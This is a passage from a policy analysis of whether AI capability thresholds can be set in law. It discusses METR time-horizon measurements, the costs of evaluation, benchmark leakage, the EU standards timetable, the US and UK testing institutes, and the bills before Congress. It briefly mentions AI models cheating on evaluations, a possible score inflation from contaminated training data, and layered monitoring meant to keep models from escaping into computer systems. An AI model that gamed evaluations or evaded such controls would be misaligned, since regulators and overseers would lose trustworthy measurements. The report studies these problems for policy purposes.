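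More money would only partly solve the shortage. Critics in the "bigger boat" post thought METR could simply add longer tasks. A METR employee replied that these are hard to make for reasons other than cost. The employee added that models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks METR made with Epoch, before it was finished. Another reply noted that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so tasks that can be scored automatically represent it less well.

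To keep up with the frontier for the life of a statute, a test would need extremely long tasks. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that rate continued for three years, time horizons would grow about 330-fold, and a test that now reaches 16 hours would need tasks of about 5,300 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work. At METR's slower long-run rate, a doubling every 196 days, it would need tasks of about 770 hours. Nobody could measure how long people take on such tasks before the result was out of date.

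### What an adequate test would cost

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) models what happens when testers can't afford to keep up. Bova assumes that time horizons double every seven months and simulates an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030. Bova estimates from METR's data that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run.

An adequate evaluation, in Bova's definition, includes tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Let b and u be the lengths of the shortest and longest tasks, counted in doublings from one second, and let r be the number of tasks per doubling. If the shortest possible task costs one unit, the total is:

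Cost = r × (2^u − 2^b) / ln 2

When a test's tasks span a wide range of lengths, those in the top doubling of length cost about as much as all the shorter ones combined, so a tester whose budget is halved loses roughly that top doubling. The whole range also has to shift toward longer tasks as models improve. If task lengths doubled every seven months, the cost of an adequate test would rise about 35-fold in three years, unless computing became cheaper.

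Bova then asks when testers would notice a model crossing a threshold of 2^20 seconds (291 hours) if they dropped the hardest tasks to save money. The answer depends on how they turn results into a score. With a weighted sum of success rates, Bova's version of current practice, testers noticed late and, increasingly often, not at all. With METR's fitted curve, they noticed on time even under large cuts.

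That result is encouraging, but it follows partly from the simulation's design. Bova generates the simulated results from the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, so success on short tasks can be used to predict success on long ones. Real models may not follow the curve as closely, and Bova found that its slope varied considerably between them. The simulation also leaves out the difficulty of eliciting a model's full ability. It is good evidence for recording how hard each task is, but weaker evidence for letting a regulator skip the hardest ones.

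### Comparing one version of a test with the next

Replacing tasks that are no longer informative changes the measurement. When METR introduced its current suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change in tasks would have moved GPT-5 past a legal threshold of three hours. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its old list, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

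*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models' time horizons on METR's old and new suites to examine whether public evidence is enough to connect the two sets of measurements. When one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was typically about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A regulator therefore couldn't convert an old threshold to the new suite with a single multiplier. Seven models are also too few to establish the relationship precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from simple proportionality would take about 31 models, under favourable assumptions.

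The audit covers 62 models up to August 2026, and only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate. Seven models provide very little evidence for adjusting a compute threshold using capability results. METR also supplied 73% of the substantive measurements, so an error in its method would affect most of the record.

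Costa works alone, chose the sample by hand and says the percentages describe only this record, but the basic problem doesn't depend on them. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping a group of old models, ideally open-weight ones that no company can withdraw, and running every new version of the test on them before the old version lapses.

### Why a fixed line asks less of a test

Most of these difficulties concern testing frontier models. An absolute threshold stays fixed as models improve, and its test only needs to be accurate near that threshold, so even a saturated benchmark can still be used.

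FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, but it would still clearly show that Astra is above a threshold set at 50%. If a model's true success rate on such problems were exactly 50%, and the problems were independent, it would solve 40 or more of the 41 private problems about once in 50 billion attempts at the full set.

The same reasoning settles some disputes about procedure. If the law's threshold were a time horizon of four hours instead of 48, a court wouldn't have to choose between the three methods of counting cheating, because all of them would put GPT-5.6 Sol above the threshold. Even the lowest interval starts at five hours.

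A fixed capability threshold also stops the rise in cost that follows from Bova's assumptions, because the range of useful tasks no longer moves. The regulator could spend its whole budget on a few hundred good tasks of similar difficulty and audit them thoroughly. By 2029 every frontier model might pass easily, but the test could still show when smaller and cheaper models reached the same level, including those trained with too little compute to meet the EU or California compute thresholds.

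This reply doesn't help a relative threshold such as the EU's, which needs new tests whenever the old ones saturate. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the tests every six months.

It also fails if the dangerous level is above the test's ceiling. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement without a robust measurement of the model. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may well have been the right judgement, but a court would be wary of basing a finding on the developer's figures, particularly since OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

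Leaked tasks are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold than for one that changes, because a fixed test is in use for longer. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of software exploits and 39% on one rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may be harder. But if the scores differ because Astra's training data included the historical vulnerabilities, a model whose real skill was below 50% would have crossed a 50% threshold on the old test. This error would grow as more solutions reached the internet.

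Keeping the tasks secret helps only if the developer can't see them either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the 20 that Epoch withheld. There is therefore no sign that the access helped, but a court would still want a test that neither side owned.

Finally, a model can score far above a threshold that has little to do with harm. ARC Prize says that saturating its benchmark would not prove a model has general intelligence, and a near-perfect score in mathematics is even weaker evidence that a model could help someone make biological weapons. The biology trial suggested that written tests can overstate what novices achieve in a laboratory, and a higher score doesn't by itself close that gap. Fixed thresholds are therefore most promising in areas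 such as hacking, where a test can safely replicate the crime and a regulator can keep writing new tasks of the same difficulty.

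## Whether standards bodies and government institutes can deliver in time

Even where a fixed threshold looks feasible, as it may for hacking, someone has to write the test procedure and run the tests. Standards bodies usually write such procedures, and government institutes are well placed to run the tests. Europe's standards bodies have left frontier models out of their current programme and have fallen well over a year behind on standards for other kinds of AI. The American government has set its own capability threshold but kept it secret.

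### Europe's timetable

The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into detailed specifications. A company that follows one is presumed to meet those requirements, so an authority that disagrees has to prove that it doesn't. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national standards organisations from 34 countries, to write standards for the Act.

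The delivery date has changed several times since. The dates below come from slides shown to EU governments (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025) and from CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

| Date of the plan | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | August 2026 |
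| September 2025 | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Euronews (2025) gave the original date as August 2025, which would make the delay four months shorter. Based on the slides' figures, the expected date moved back by 18 to 20 months during the 29 months between the first and last plans, or about two months for every three that passed.

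None of this work would produce a capability threshold for a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards in progress are for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. The subjects closest to evaluation are accuracy and robustness, which concern how well a system does its intended job, not what it could do for someone who misuses it.

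Developers of general-purpose models instead have the voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of compliance. Neither the slides nor the FAQ contains a date for a standard on testing these models, or a prediction of when a capability threshold will be feasible.

International standards may not fill the gap quickly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps organisations set up a system for managing AI. A company could comply fully with it whatever its models scored on tests. Even on management, the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the Act's, and it asked for a new European standard.

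If the European Commission requested a frontier standard in January 2027 and CEN-CENELEC needed the same 41 to 43 months as for its first AI standards, the standard would arrive in mid-2030. The Commission would then have to review it before companies could rely on it in law. This projection rests on a single case, and a standard for one narrow skill might take much less time than a set covering ten subjects.

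### Why the standards were late

According to the slides, the causes are the difficulty of the subject and the need for consensus. The participants come from more than 20 countries and represent companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. Many had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the work closely, described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

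In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experienced members to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

A capability standard would probably be harder to agree on. The committee would include companies whose duties depended on the result, and each could argue for tasks on which its own models did badly. A slow process would also be poorly suited to choosing the tasks, since hard AI benchmarks have stayed hard for about a year. The standard could instead specify how to build, audit and score a test, and let a regulator replace the tasks.

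The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Missing standards were part of the reason. Smith wrote beforehand that delays to the standards had brought the law's timetable into question, and CMS reported that they had prompted suggestions to postpone parts of the Act. Neither source shows how much weight legislators gave to standards compared with other complaints about the law. The 16-month postponement is close to the standards' delay of 18 to 20 months, but that could be a coincidence.

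A law can take effect even if the standard meant to support it is late. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman told Euronews that the Commission might consider guiding companies with temporary alternatives. A legislature could do something similar for frontier models by letting a regulator publish an interim test method, though a company could challenge that method more easily than one its own industry had helped to write.

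### Dates in statutes as forecasts

When legislators set a future date for a duty, they imply that companies and officials will be able to carry it out by then. Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The audits are yearly and begin in 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that duty before passing the bill. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

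The Illinois date suggests that the state's legislators expected enough competent auditors to exist by 2028. The date is very weak evidence about capability thresholds, since auditors can check compliance long before they can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Legislators also choose dates for reasons unrelated to testing, such as giving companies time to prepare or winning the last few votes. California's removal of the 2030 duty doesn't show that anyone thought audits would be impossible by then.

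Review dates are even weaker evidence, because the reviews are due whether or not tests have improved. The Commission must report in 2029, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. No date is set for the Commission to use its power to amend the 10^25 threshold.

In 2024 the EU's legislators kept August 2026 as the date when most high-risk duties would apply, implicitly forecasting that the standards, then due in April 2025, would be ready in time. They had to change the date once it became clear that the standards would not be ready. One failed forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to read 2028 or 2030 as a careful estimate of when tests will work.

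### The British and American institutes

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are their governments' main offices for testing frontier models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, so in principle it could write a standard as well as run the tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares CAISI with UK AISI.

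| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost six times CAISI's, which implies nearly $90 million | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | A small team with strong technical skills |
| Access | Has tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with several developers; over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Authority | No direct regulatory powers, but influence across government | Neither developers nor other agencies have to follow its advice |
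| Publication | Publishes research and guidance | Barred from publishing its model assessments since June 2026 |

CAISI's access to models looks better than its budget would suggest. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test models in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it has also begun an initiative on standards for AI agents.

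Over 40 evaluations of this kind could help a legislature a lot, because researchers could study how often CAISI's conclusions held up later and how far they differed from the developers' own. But a month after the announcement, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't estimate its error rates. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* called the restriction censorship of public-facing civilian bodies.

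CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Department of Commerce took down a web page about the testing agreements and did not explain why. A company facing a legal duty could cite these events as evidence that an unfavourable test result was politically motivated.

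UK AISI seems to be getting more from its tests than CAISI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests a difference in skill but doesn't measure it fairly, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. UK AISI is not preparing to set a pass mark. Its October 2026 guidance on gaps in evaluation, which Daws (2026) covered in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, concerns technical practice.

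Congress could fix the shortage of money fairly easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would put CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to authorise. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than the British figure. Extra money would pay for more testers and tasks, but developers would still be free to ignore the results.

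### A threshold in a classified file

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the United States a capability threshold that the public can't read. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic surveillance agency, determines that level after consulting other officials.

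Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework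 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Crossing this threshold leads only to a request for a month's early access, so an imperfect test may be good enough. It isn't a fixed legal threshold, because crossing it doesn't change what the law requires of a developer.

The government took much harsher action that summer without any published threshold. It used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, shutting down the company's frontier models for 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Concern about capability seems to have played a part, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the government as requiring Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

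Test results may have mattered much less. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the findings had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. The episode is therefore weak evidence that evaluations are ready to carry legal consequences, though it does suggest that a government with broad existing powers may act before they are ready.

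### Whether the threshold should be secret

Keeping a test of models' hacking ability secret has practical advantages. A published test could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most and which models come closest to exploiting them. Secrecy also makes the test harder for developers to game.

De Mooy, a policy consultant who criticises the framework, accepts part of this case. She considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle and thinks some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects that the government has also hidden the rule. Export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the evidence it requires, so that a developer could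 predict before training ends whether its model would qualify.

The comparison with encryption only partly works, because nobody can read a model's hacking ability from its design the way an engineer can read the length of a key. A developer that knew the wording of a threshold but not the test tasks would still have to guess how close its model was. But it could run similar tests and prepare, which it couldn't do if the threshold were entirely secret.

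De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. She asks for written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly public statistics. The executive order provides none of these, and it states that it creates no right enforceable in court. That may be tolerable while the review is voluntary, but a court would have trouble upholding a penalty against a company for crossing a threshold it had no way of knowing.

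Nobody outside the government can check the threshold either. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. Liu proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with government agencies making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

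The Congressional Research Service raises different problems. Major developers might decline to take part, the secret criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details of many models in one place, which could attract attackers.

### Voluntary deadlines and bills in Congress

The White House accord of September 2026 sets deadlines but no capability threshold, and no agency can penalise a company that breaks it. Its signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check that the monitoring works, outside auditors examine both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure problems are fixed.

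On 3 December the signatories agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These standards concern whether companies can keep their models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. A developer could meet them with a model of any ability if it controlled the model well.

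At about the same time, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend ways to oversee AI. Trump created it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would sort developers into tiers by revenue and spending. The large tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and the very large tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The bill's requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Its definition of catastrophic risk closely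 follows SB 53's.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that addressed outdated tests through the licensing of auditors. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors, and an auditor could have lost its licence for using obsolete methods, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Congress would not have had to choose or update tests, but someone would still have had to decide when a method had become obsolete.

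The AI Kill Switch Act also avoids measuring capability. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. But incidents during structured testing don't count, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

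These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they pass first. Democrats then take control of both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones. Democrats' majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto, so a law before 2029 would probably need Trump's agreement.

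The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by a Democrat and a Republican, would go furthest in giving test results legal force. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before deployment. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying.

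An evaluation could then delay a model's deployment, which is the most demanding use of a test. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The biology trial of 2025 gave participants eight weeks in the laboratory, so a similar trial would leave only a few days, even with the extension, to recruit people and analyse the results. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.
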